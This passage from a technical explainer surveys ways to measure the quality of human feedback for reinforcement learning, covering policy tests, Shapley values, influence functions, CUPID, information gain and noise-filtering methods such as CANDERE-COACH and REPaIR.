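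A policy test therefore measures the combined effect of the teacher, the instructions she received, the interpretation of her signals and the learner. It can compare teachers only if the other three stay the same. Even then, the ranking may depend on the settings. A learner that assumes C = 0.9 would follow every signal more closely, which would probably help the most careful teachers and hurt the least careful. The test also grades a feedback set as a whole. Grading one signal requires something like retraining without it.

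Treating silence as approval worked better even for teachers who had been told that silence meant "bad". One explanation is that people naturally stay silent when satisfied, and instructions don't change this much. The result could also come from the choice of videos. Pac-Man won some of the recorded games, whereas a random policy almost always dies, so the moves in the videos were better than random. Approving all of them would steer a new agent towards sensible play, whatever the teacher meant by her silence.

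To check this, Cederborg and colleagues created one feedback set that approved every move in the videos and another that disapproved of every move. Agents learned significantly better from constant approval. Constant approval is therefore a useful second baseline, because a teacher who pressed "c" after every move without watching would get the same score, and attentive teachers should do better. Cederborg and colleagues don't report how the human teachers compared with constant approval, so some of the 36-point gain on board 2 may have come from the choice of videos.

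### Learners that do well with bad feedback

With some learning methods, a policy can perform well even when the feedback was bad, so testing the policy may not reveal the problem at all. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from recordings and cannot try out actions. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards with their signs reversed. In a task where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, the resulting agents often performed much better than the policy that produced the recordings. In some cases they outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

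This can happen in a small grid with a key and some lava. Recordings end early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. Offline learners avoid situations the recordings don't cover, so they prefer routes with long recordings. Those routes lead to the key, so the learner solves the task because of where the recordings end, almost regardless of the rewards.

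A teacher who had every signal backwards would get a perfect score on a policy test in this grid. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found the same problem in many standard test environments, where a reward of zero or a constant worked about as well as the true reward, or better. An earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), compared four learning algorithms. Agents often reached expert level with a meaningless reward when the recordings showed only experts, but did much worse with one when the recordings were random or covered many tasks.

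It is therefore worth training an agent on a constant reward before asking anyone for feedback. If the agent scores 90 with a constant reward and 100 with the true reward, only 10 points remain to distinguish a good teacher from a careless one. Li, Misra and colleagues recommend testing offline learners on wrong rewards as well as true ones. The equivalent test for a feedback set is to reverse the signals or shuffle them among the moves. If the agent does equally well after that, its success can't be used to judge the teacher.

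### Agents that succeed only once

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) describes two ways in which judging a reward model by the agent it trains can go wrong. The learning algorithm may fail to find a good policy even when the reward model is good, which makes the feedback look worse than it was. The agent may also behave well when the reward model is wrong, because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in one environment, and the feedback then looks better than it was.

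Changing the learner can reveal both problems. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) first trained an agent and a reward model together over several rounds, in which a simulated annotator compared clips of the agent. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, McKinney and colleagues varied how much the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons and the simulated annotator's error rate for any given pair the same. With more practice, the original agents performed better, but new agents trained from the resulting feedback performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-practised agent produced mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learned little about a beginner's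 clumsy movements. Someone who tested only the original agents would have preferred the feedback that was worse for training a new one.

This pattern didn't appear in their small grid environments, but the design of the reward model still affected the results there. In a grid with two rooms, the agent earned points for staying in the inner room. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original agents and almost as many did much worse. When the experimenters averaged five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with one model as with five, so testing only the originals would not have revealed the difference.

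A designer should therefore repeat a policy test with a new agent, a different learning algorithm and, where possible, a different environment. If one teacher's feedback produces the best policy each time, the most likely reason is her judgement. Cederborg and colleagues' results on two boards are a modest example. The five conditions ranked in the same order on both, except that the oracle and the "silence means good" group swapped third and fourth place, with scores too close to tell apart.

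*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that even a single test takes a lot of resources and gives a noisy result, and that nobody knows which choices of algorithm, network and computing budget affect the result most. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) skips the policy test for this reason. It measures how similarly the learned and true reward functions rank a varied set of recorded behaviours. The set includes mediocre and bad behaviour, which a trained agent may never show. However, this method requires knowing the true reward function, and it doesn't show whether an agent will learn from the rewards.

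### Scores that leave out the teacher's goal

A policy test can also underrate good feedback because the score leaves out something the teacher cares about. For example, a teacher who wants Pac-Man to keep away from the ghost might teach it a detour of four extra steps. Pac-Man then does exactly what she wanted, but scores 4 points less in every game it would have won without the detour.

The designer can look for this by measuring other things, such as the agent's average distance from the ghost. He can also ask teachers to choose between the finished agents without telling them which one learned from their feedback. It is uncertain whether people can judge the agents well. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have paid more attention to how agents can learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

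Asking the teacher to judge the trained agent also lets her mistakes affect the test. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that when human approval is used both to train an agent and to evaluate it, the errors in training and evaluation will be correlated. A teacher who wrongly believes that following the ghost is dangerous will disapprove of the move during training and then prefer the agent that avoids it. The game's score would reveal her mistake but would not reflect a legitimate preference for caution, so the designer needs both the score and the teacher's judgment.

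### Policy tests and alternatives in 2026

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses a policy test to compare two ways of learning from the same ratings. The paper's method, R4, takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and compares these ranks with the person's ratings. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the mean squared error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this error. The older method, RbRL, trains the reward model to place each clip's predicted total within a fixed range for its rating.

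Eight people took part. Seven rated clips of Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target, and six rated clips of Hopper, the one-legged robot. Everyone saw the same clips for a task but chose their own rating scale, and they used between 4 and 12 classes. Kharyal and colleagues took 100 ratings from each person for each task, so that everyone's feedback was equal in quantity. They then trained five reward models on each person's ratings and one agent on each reward model. The table gives the agents' average scores, measured by the game's own reward. Reacher's scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

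| Task and score | R4 | RbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, final | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Reacher, area under the learning curve | −14,841 | −23,085 |
| Hopper, final | 1,410 | 724 |
| Hopper, area under the learning curve | 213,166 | 105,723 |

On Hopper, the same ratings produced policies that scored about twice as high with R4 as with RbRL. A designer who had used only RbRL might have blamed the raters for the lower scores. The final scores and learning curves agree, and all four differences are statistically significant. Judging from the published figures, the significance tests used five or six independent results per method. That is close to the number of people and far below the 30 or more training runs, so Kharyal and colleagues seem to have avoided the mistake of treating each run as a separate person. But six people is a very small sample, especially for drawing conclusions about how raters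 differ.

People often gave different ratings to clips with similar game rewards. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that human feedback can capture preferences the game's reward leaves out. That may be true, since they had told participants to value slow, controlled movements in Reacher, but the differences could also be noise. Scoring the agents by the game's reward can't distinguish such preferences from noise, because it measures only what that reward includes.

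Research on robots that work alongside people often measures feedback in other ways. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which people's feedback trained a robot. Eight counted how much feedback people gave, but only two measured whether it was correct. Ten of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants.

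Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual-reality experiment with 44 people. Participants sorted crates that a robot carried around a workshop, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot kept enough distance from others. The system asked 21 people for a rating after every third delivery, and the other 23 chose when to give one. Those who chose when to rate gave fewer ratings on average (5.2 against 9.2), but a smaller share were positive (78% against 93%), so they gave roughly twice as many thumbs-down (about 1.2 per person against 0.6).

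Coroiu and colleagues compared this feedback with a questionnaire about how safe people had felt and with how close the robot had come to a collision, but they didn't use the feedback to train a robot. Feeling one unit safer on the questionnaire's standardised scale multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by about 2.9 when people chose when to give feedback, but by only 1.07 when the system asked for it. The statistical model treated all of a person's signals as independent, so these results are probably less certain than they look.

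Coroiu and colleagues' figures don't support their further suggestion that feedback was more sensitive to physical danger when people chose to give it than when the system asked for it. As danger to the person increased, a thumbs-up became slightly less likely when the system asked, but its likelihood hardly changed when people chose the moment. The difference between these two effects was also too uncertain to rule out zero.

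The link with perceived safety is stronger evidence, but it is between two reports from the same person and doesn't show what a robot would learn. A robot could learn more from five signals that reflect how safe someone feels than from nine that are mostly "yes", or five could be too few to learn from. Training the same learner on both kinds of feedback would show which works better for that learner, if the score included how safe people felt around the resulting robot.

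## Measuring the effect of a single piece of feedback

A policy test gives one score to a whole feedback set. To score a single signal, the designer can delete it, train the agent again and see how much the result changes. This is leave-one-out retraining. If v(N) is the average score of agents that learn from the complete set N, the effect of signal i is

v(N) − v(N without i)

A positive result means the signal helped. For a set of 300 signals, the designer has to test 301 sets: the complete one and 300 others, each missing a different signal. If several teachers contributed, the designer can score one of them by removing all of that teacher's signals at once.

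### Sharing credit between signals

Suppose a teacher presses "correct" three times for the same move, and any one of these presses is enough to teach it. Let v be 1 if the agent learns the move and 0 if it doesn't. Removing one press leaves v at 1 because the other two remain, so leave-one-out gives each press a score of 0. But removing all three would reduce v to 0, because the agent would no longer learn the move.

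Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, avoid this. Imagine adding the signals one at a time in a random order and recording how much the score rises when signal i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other signals. |S| is the number of signals in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the signals in S come before i. For example, three presses can arrive in six orders. Each press comes first in two of them, where it adds 1, and adds 0 in the other four, so its Shapley value is one third.

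Leave-one-out is the right measure for deciding whether to delete a single press or spend time checking it. It is misleading for decisions about several, because a designer who deleted every signal with a score of 0 would delete all three presses. Shapley values are better for dividing pay, because they always add up to the total gain, but they don't show what would happen if one signal were removed. If the agent needed all three presses to learn the move, each would still have a Shapley value of one third but a leave-one-out score of 1.

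Shapley values also depend on what counts as one contribution. If Ann gave one of the three sufficient presses and Ben gave two, adding up the values of their presses would give Ben twice as much credit as Ann, even though his second press only repeated his first. Treating each teacher's feedback as a single contribution gives each of them half the credit.

Grouping signals by teacher also saves a lot of computing. Exact Shapley values for four teachers require testing 16 sets, including the empty one, while 300 separate signals have about 2 × 10^90 possible sets. The designer can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which signals are added, but 100 orders of 300 signals would still mean training agents on up to 30,000 sets.

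### When luck is larger than the effect

The total computation depends on both the number of sets and the number of training runs per set, and each set needs many runs. In the Pac-Man experiment, the scores of agents with identical feedback from the oracle had a standard deviation of 10.1 points on board 2. With 30 runs for the complete set and 30 without one signal, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of 10.1 × √(2/30) = 2.6 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take 2 × 10.1² / 0.5², or about 816 runs per set.

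Even that is probably not enough. People who had no instructions about silence added 36 points on this board. If a teacher gave 300 signals that contributed equally, each would be worth 0.12 points. The designer would need about 57,000 runs per set, or 17 million for all 301 sets, to bring the standard error down to half of that effect.

Real signals don't contribute equally. One that teaches Pac-Man to escape the ghost might be worth several points, but it is hard to find among 300. With 30 runs per set, about 15 useless signals would show a statistically significant effect by chance. All the comparisons also share the same runs for the complete set, so if those runs happened to score high on average, every signal would look useful.

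Starting both agents from the same random seed removes some of the noise, because their games can stay identical until the missing signal first changes a move. Testing larger groups of signals helps more. If 100 of the signals together add 12 points, 30 runs per set are enough to detect the effect. The designer could therefore first compare early signals with late ones, or signals about the ghost with signals about pellets, then retrain without individual signals only where a group has a large effect.

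Another measure, less noisy than the score, is how much a signal changes the agent's probability of choosing an action. In policy shaping, a new agent goes left 36% of the time after two "correct" signals for that move and 32% after one. The second signal's effect of about 4 percentage points comes directly from the formula, so measuring it requires no training and involves no random variation. This measure doesn't show whether the change is an improvement.

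### Estimating the effect without retraining

For a model with adjustable parameters, such as a reward model, influence functions estimate the effect of removing one item from calculations on the trained model. The idea is to ask how the model would change if that item counted slightly more in training. The designer chooses a quantity f that he cares about, such as the model's error on a set of test questions. The influence of item i on f is

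−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the item, and ∇ℓᵢ and ∇f are the rates at which ℓᵢ and f change with each parameter. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their fitted values. Removing one of n items reduces its weight by 1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −1/n times the influence.

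For example, suppose a reward model's only parameter is the reward gap between two clips, and annotators compare the clips 100 times, preferring the first 73 times. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of ln(73/27) = 0.995. A label for the second clip has a gradient of 0.73, and H is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197. Removing one such label should therefore widen the gap by 0.73 / (0.197 × 100) = 0.037, and refitting without it widens the gap by 0.038. Removing a label for the first clip should narrow the gap by 0.0137, and refitting narrows it by 0.0138.

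The estimate is linear, so it is accurate only for small changes. With ten comparisons split 7 to 3, removing one of the three minority labels widens the gap by 0.41, but the estimate is 0.33. In the larger set, the estimates for all 27 minority labels add up to an increase of 1, but removing all of them would make the best-fitting gap infinite, because every remaining label is for the first clip.

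If training adjusts 42 million parameters, H has about 1.8 × 10^15 entries, too many to compute exactly. The theory also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which neural network training does not guarantee.

### Finding bad preference labels

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee et al., 2025) applied the method to a reward model with 42 million adjustable parameters, built on the language model Llama-3-8B. It approximated H with products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes by shuffling its entries, giving them random signs and adding them up in groups. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation another 92 seconds. The earlier method it built on took 28.8 hours. Leave-one-out would require training the reward model 100,001 times.

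In the first experiment, the researchers deliberately reversed some of the labels in a set of 15,000 human comparisons of answers from an AI assistant. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer and, in a second set, 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer, meaning one that flatters the user or agrees too readily. They then calculated how much each label increased the model's error on a separate validation set. For length, this set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the annotator had preferred the shorter answer, and for sycophancy, 171 in which the annotator had preferred the less sycophantic one.

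Influence functions gave a randomly chosen reversed label a more harmful score than a randomly chosen original label 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and other statistical methods reached about 60%. Influence functions also detected more reversed labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same rate of false alarms, but both models are now old, so newer ones might do better.

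A detector with a success rate of 80% still raises many false alarms when errors are rare. It might catch 70% of the deliberately reversed labels while flagging 25% of the others. Among 15,000 comparisons with 984 reversed labels, it would flag 689 of those and about 3,500 of the others, so only one flagged label in six would be a reversed one.

The most harmful scores are more reliable. Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original data, without planted errors, and had people check the 100 labels with the most harmful scores for length. The checkers judged 47 to be wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be wrong, 69 right and 18 ties. Checking the labels with the most harmful scores first would find mistakes more than three times as fast as checking at random, but deleting all 100 unchecked would discard 38 correct labels.

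The results depend heavily on the choice of validation set. The 2,629 comparisons were those, out of a larger set of 6,121, in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer. If the shorter answer wins every comparison in the validation set, a label that favours a long answer for good reasons can look harmful. The validation set acts as an answer key and carries the same risk of building in the designer's preferences. It can be small, since 50 comparisons were enough to detect the planted errors, but it has to resemble the training data. When the validation set came from another collection of comparisons, the success rate for length fell from 80% to 62%.

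### Turning label scores into advice for a teacher

Influence scores for individual labels can also help an annotator improve. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, who had time for only 432 comparisons, and a less skilled annotator, Bob, who labelled 8,218. Both saw the same human ratings of each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice gave correctness the most weight and counted verbosity slightly against an answer. In one version, Bob gave complexity and verbosity about three times as much weight as correctness.

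The experimenters scored each of Bob's labels by its influence on the reward model's error on Alice's comparisons. They then used a standard classifier to find the weights that best separated his helpful labels from his harmful ones, and gave him those weights. Across five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice started at about 73% and rose by 15.8% on average. Two other ways of choosing helpful and harmful labels made the agreement worse.

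Although the labels were much better, the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. Perhaps the model had already learned most of what it could from Bob's original labels, since he agreed with Alice on nearly three quarters of them. The simulation also makes Bob's task easy. A real annotator might rate correctness differently from the expert and couldn't adopt four new weights exactly. Min and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

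### From a robot's failures back to its demonstrations

Min and colleagues measured the effect of labels on a reward model, not on an agent's behaviour. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration changes the success rate of a robot that learns by imitating between 120 and 160 human demonstrations of a task.

The designer can't differentiate the success rate directly because it depends on how objects in the world move. CUPID instead runs the trained robot repeatedly and scores each attempt 1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in an attempt, an influence function estimates how much a given demonstration made that action more likely. CUPID adds up these estimates, multiplies the total by the attempt's score, divides by the attempt's length and averages over all attempts. Suppose a demonstration's total, after dividing by length, is 3 in a successful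 attempt and 5 in a failed one. Its estimated influence from these two attempts is (3 − 5) / 2 = −1, so removing it should raise the success rate.

Agia and colleagues used 100 attempts per task in simulation and 25 on a real robot. That is too few to estimate the exact effect of each demonstration well, but sorting demonstrations into better and worse is easier. In simulation, the ranking stabilized after 25 to 50 attempts on two tasks and 50 to 100 on the hardest. The influence calculations took about as much computation as training the robot once.

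In one real task, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. People had demonstrated this 80 times by sliding the bin and 40 times by first picking it up and putting it down in front of the shelf. Before the test, the experimenters changed the bin's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The robot always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced these failures to the sliding demonstrations. After it removed some of them, or chose new demonstrations to add, success rates rose to between 84% and 88%. A method that scored demonstrations by how predictable they were kept too many of the sliding ones because they were smoother.

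All the sliding demonstrations had succeeded when people gave them. They were correct but no longer useful, and a score based only on how they looked could not show this.

In another task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another book lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw a white background, even if there was a second book on top, which then fell. It succeeded 44% of the time. Training it on only the half of the demonstrations that CUPID kept raised this to 84%. With 25 attempts each, the difference has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so random variation between attempts is unlikely to explain it. The standard error doesn't include random variation in training, which could only be measured by training several robots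 on the same demonstrations.

The benefit of removing demonstrations varied greatly by task. On the easiest simulated task, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On another, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse, even those labeled low quality in the data set. Agia and colleagues conclude that people's ratings of a demonstration don't necessarily show how much it contributes to success.

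### How well the estimates match retraining

Neither study compared the predicted effect of removing one item with the actual effect of retraining without it. Both changed groups of items and then retrained. Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the most harmful scores and found that the new reward model was more accurate on the validation sets. Agia and colleagues trained robots on the demonstrations that CUPID selected. These results show that the rankings contain useful information, but the results could be good even if many individual scores were wrong.

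The individual scores may be inaccurate. Min and colleagues note that the worst-case error of their approximation grows with model size, and that checking it against exact influence is infeasible for a large language model. Agia and colleagues found that the most direct version of their formula worked poorly with their type of robot policy. The training actions it rated most influential rarely resembled what the robot had done. They replaced the loss with another quantity because earlier research on image generators had found that that quantity better predicted the effects of removing training data. The replacement worked in practice, but it is not guaranteed to measure the effect of removing a demonstration.

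Noise also makes it hard to check single scores against retraining. If a robot succeeds about half the time and one demonstration changes this by 1 percentage point, the designer would need 20,000 attempts per robot to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.5 points. That many attempts is possible in simulation but impractical with a real recycling bin. For now, influence scores are best used to choose which feedback to inspect first, with retraining to check any large deletion.

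Like leave-one-out, the scores also don't account for interactions between redundant items. Agia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which becomes more serious as the number of deletions grows.

### Measuring how much a signal tells the learner

Another approach is to measure how much a signal reduces the learner's uncertainty. This is its information gain. It requires no training runs if the learner keeps explicit probabilities, as in policy shaping. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the learner thinks a move is good with probability p, its entropy in bits is

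−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 when the learner is completely uncertain (p = 0.5) and 0 when it is certain. The table shows three "correct" signals in a row for one move, with C = 0.7.

| Signal | Probability that the move is good | Rise in probability | Fall in entropy | Expected fall before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "correct" | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Second "correct" | 0.845 | 0.145 | 0.259 | 0.100 |
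| Third "correct" | 0.927 | 0.082 | 0.246 | 0.063 |

The value of a press depends on its position and on the measure used. The first press raises the probability most, but the second reduces entropy most, because entropy changes slowly when the probability is near 0.5. The Shapley value averages each press's effect over all positions, which gives every press a probability rise of 0.142.

The last column is the useful one for deciding what to ask next, because the learner has to choose a question before it gets the answer. After two "correct" signals, the probability of a third is 0.638, and it would reduce entropy by 0.246 bits. Otherwise the signal is "bad", which would bring the probability that the move is correct back to 0.7 and increase entropy by 0.259 bits. On average, entropy would fall by 0.063 bits, about half the expected fall from asking about a new move.

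The fall in entropy is a poor measure of a signal's quality after it arrives. Suppose the move is bad and a teacher objects after two mistaken "correct" signals. Her objection is right, but it scores −0.259 because it makes the learner less certain. Its score is 0.095 bits under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a belief has moved in either direction.

Neither measure shows whether the signal is right. A designer who knows the correct answer can measure how the signal changes the probability the learner assigns to it. An accurate first signal raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of log₂(0.7/0.5) = 0.485 bits. A mistaken one lowers it to 0.3, a loss of 0.737 bits. If the teacher is right 70% of the time, the average is again a gain of 0.119 bits. But if she is guessing, the average is a loss of 0.126 bits, while the learner still calculates a gain of 0.119.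 The accuracy of information gain therefore depends on the accuracy of the learner's estimate of C.

### Narrowing down the reward function

For a learner that infers a reward function, information gain can be shown geometrically. Suppose the reward is w₁ for each white square the agent crosses and w₂ for each grey one. If only the relative sizes and signs of the weights matter, the possible rewards correspond to directions on a circle. A perfectly reliable teacher prefers a path with three white squares and one grey square to a path with one white and two grey, so 3w₁ + w₂ is at least w₁ + 2w₂. This rules out half of the circle, leaving 180 degrees. If she also prefers a path with one white and three grey squares to a path with two white and four grey, only 72 degrees remain, and w₂ is negative in all those directions. A third comparison that shows only that she dislikes grey squares rules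 out nothing more, although it is as correct as the other two.

*Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, compares four types of feedback by the size of the remaining region: comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. In a grid of six squares with a very large amount of simulated feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A comparison can involve any two paths, whereas a correction compares two paths from the same starting point. A demonstration shows only that one path is at least as good as the others from that point. A stop compares a path with its own beginning, so it gives no information about squares the path never visits.

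The order changes when feedback is scarce. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) limited each type to five pieces of feedback. Demonstrations then left the smallest region, because one demonstration implies many comparisons. Comparisons came next, followed by corrections and stops. Counting each demonstration as one piece of feedback favors demonstrations, though, since showing a robot a whole task usually takes more effort than choosing between two clips.

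The environment in which the teacher gives feedback also matters. The 2026 paper proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to distinguish between rewards that another environment would separate. Its algorithm, HSCOT, first chooses the environments that can reveal the most about the reward, then the most informative feedback within them. In tests on 50 simulated grid layouts, ten were not used for teaching. On those ten, agents taught with HSCOT's choices performed perfectly or almost perfectly, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to larger errors.

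In a grid with lava, randomly chosen emergency stops were more informative than randomly chosen comparisons, although comparisons are always more informative when both are unlimited. Stops tended to occur just before the agent entered the lava, which was the worst mistake, while the two paths in a random comparison rarely differed in whether they touched it. HSCOT can't be used to grade a human teacher because it needs the true reward function to choose the feedback and assumes that the teacher never makes mistakes.

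### When more information doesn't improve behaviour

A learner can gain information that doesn't change its behavior. In a five-by-five grid, Larian and colleagues found that comparisons reduced uncertainty about the reward faster than corrections did, but corrections led to good policies sooner. They suggest that corrections work especially well in tasks with a goal to reach.

They also tested two rules for deciding when a learner has had enough feedback. One stops when entropy has fallen far enough, and the other when the learner's regret is small with 95% confidence. Regret here is the gap between the learner's policy and the best one, divided by the gap between a random policy and the best one. If the best policy earns 100 points, a random one 20 and the learner 92, its regret is 8/80 = 0.1. The true reward is unknown, so the learner calculates its regret under many reward functions that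 fit the feedback.

The table shows how well each rule identified the right moment to stop. The F1 score combines the share of the rule's stops that were justified with the share of justified stops that the rule found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Regret rule | Entropy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Comparisons | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Corrections | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Emergency stops | 0.05 | 0.02 |

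The regret rule did better with every type of feedback, which makes sense because many reward functions lead to the same good policy. But it was accurate only with demonstrations. Part of its lead may also come from the choice of thresholds. The scores are averages over a range of thresholds, some of which required up to 60% of the greatest possible reduction in entropy. In the published curves, the average reduction didn't go much above 25%, so the entropy rule would rarely have stopped under the stricter ones.

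The same calculation could score a single signal by how much it lowers the learner's expected regret. A comparison that settles how bad the grey squares are would score zero if the agent already avoids them, however much it reduced entropy. This score comes closer to measuring usefulness than information gain does, and when the designer can compute the best policy exactly, it doesn't depend on the luck of training runs. But a learner that trusts a bad teacher would calculate a low regret for a bad policy, so the score still depends on the learner knowing how reliable the teacher is.

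## Correcting doubtful feedback while the agent learns

Retraining and policy tests measure the quality of feedback after an agent has learned from it. Some learners instead check each signal during training against a second source of information, then follow, ignore or reverse the signal. The second source is usually a sparse reward, such as points the agent gets only when it wins.

### What a wrong value of C costs

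In the original form of policy shaping, C stays fixed throughout training. When Griffith and colleagues simulated a teacher who was right 80% of the time, an agent that assumed 55% gained almost nothing. An agent that assumed the teacher was always right learned faster than one that assumed the true 80%, in both Pac-Man and Frogger. They therefore recommend setting C just above the true value, although they warn that an overestimate can lead to a bad policy when feedback is rare.

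This is the opposite of Ghosal and colleagues' advice to choose a low value when in doubt. One likely reason is that the Pac-Man and Frogger agents also learned from the game's score, which limited the damage from wrong signals.

Overconfidence is dangerous when feedback is rare. Suppose a teacher mistakenly presses "bad" for a good move that a new agent with four moves would otherwise choose 25% of the time. If the agent judges each move separately, it now chooses this one 23% of the time at C = 0.55, 12% at C = 0.8 and 0.7% at C = 0.99. The teacher can correct her mistake only when the agent tries the move again, which at C = 0.99 takes about 150 visits to the same state on average.

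### Error rates that depend on the move

A single C also assumes that the teacher misjudges good and bad moves equally often. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues gave their agents separate rates. The agents assumed that a teacher approves of 70% of optimal moves and disapproves of 30%, but approves of 20% of other moves and disapproves of 60%. (The second pair adds up to only 80%, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.) Each approval then multiplies the odds that a move is optimal by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, while each disapproval only halves them.

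A learner that treats feedback as a reward can make a similar correction. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes work by Wang and others, who showed that a learner can remove the bias from corrupted rewards if it knows how often each true value turns into each observed one. Suppose a teacher approves 90% of good moves and 40% of bad ones, and the designer records approval as x = 1 and disapproval as x = 0. He can replace each x with

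(x − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4)

An approval now counts as 1.2 and a disapproval as −0.8. Feedback on good moves averages 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1, and feedback on bad moves averages 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, as they would with a perfect teacher. But the correction makes the feedback noisier. If the teacher approved 55% of good moves and 45% of bad ones, an approval would count as 5.5 and a disapproval as −4.5.

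The designer still has to estimate the error rates, for example with test questions or by comparing several teachers. Average rates also don't show whether mistakes are concentrated in particular situations. For example, a teacher who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits might praise impossible movements near those limits.

In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the table of counts with a neural network, which can apply feedback about one state to similar states, as a table can't. The network treats whether a move is truly optimal as a hidden variable behind the teacher's press. In simulation, the method matched or beat the alternatives on average over several settings.

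### Filtering with a few clean labels

A learner can also check feedback without any reward if it has some feedback known to be correct. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) uses such feedback to train a classifier that predicts the correct feedback for each state and action. As the agent learns, the method compares the teacher's feedback with the classifier's predictions.

Suppose the classifier gives a move a 90% probability of deserving "good". Its cross-entropy loss is 0.11 if the teacher pressed "good" and 2.30 if she pressed "bad". The method sorts each batch of signals by loss. At an assumed error rate of 40%, it keeps the 60% of signals with the lowest losses, reverses some of those with the highest losses and drops the rest. The agent and the classifier then train on the corrected batch.

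Li and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a key to open a door. The agents learned even when 40% of the feedback was wrong, and did significantly better than agents that received the same clean signals without the filter. A filter matters most when feedback is limited. With unlimited feedback, an unfiltered agent also learned to balance the pole when 40% of the signals were wrong, because correct signals still outnumbered wrong ones. But at that error rate, a learner that judges each move separately needs about 65 signals per move for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

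The teacher in these tests was a program whose errors were random and independent, and the designer set the filter's expected error rate. A real teacher's errors may follow a pattern. If the clean labels don't cover the situations she misunderstands, the classifier may learn her mistake, then treat correct signals as errors and reverse them.

### How REPaIR grades a signal

Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources (REPaIR) uses the task's reward instead of clean labels. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz designed it for tasks where success is easy to recognise but hard to reach (*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, 2020). The reward shows whether an attempt succeeded, and the teacher's feedback helps the agent find a successful one faster.

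The obvious check would be to compare each signal with the agent's own estimate of the move's value. But early in training those estimates are poor, and once they are good the agent no longer needs the feedback. REPaIR therefore uses the total reward of a whole episode, its return:

1. During an episode, the agent records each state, action and signal, and adds up the rewards.
2. At the end, it looks up the best return so far for each recorded combination of state, action and signal. If the new return is higher, it replaces the old one.
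3. It rescales this best return to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest of all the stored best returns and 1 is the highest.
4. This number is the agent's trust in a positive signal. For a negative signal, trust is 1 minus the number.
5. The agent keeps the signal if trust is at or above an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and otherwise discards it.

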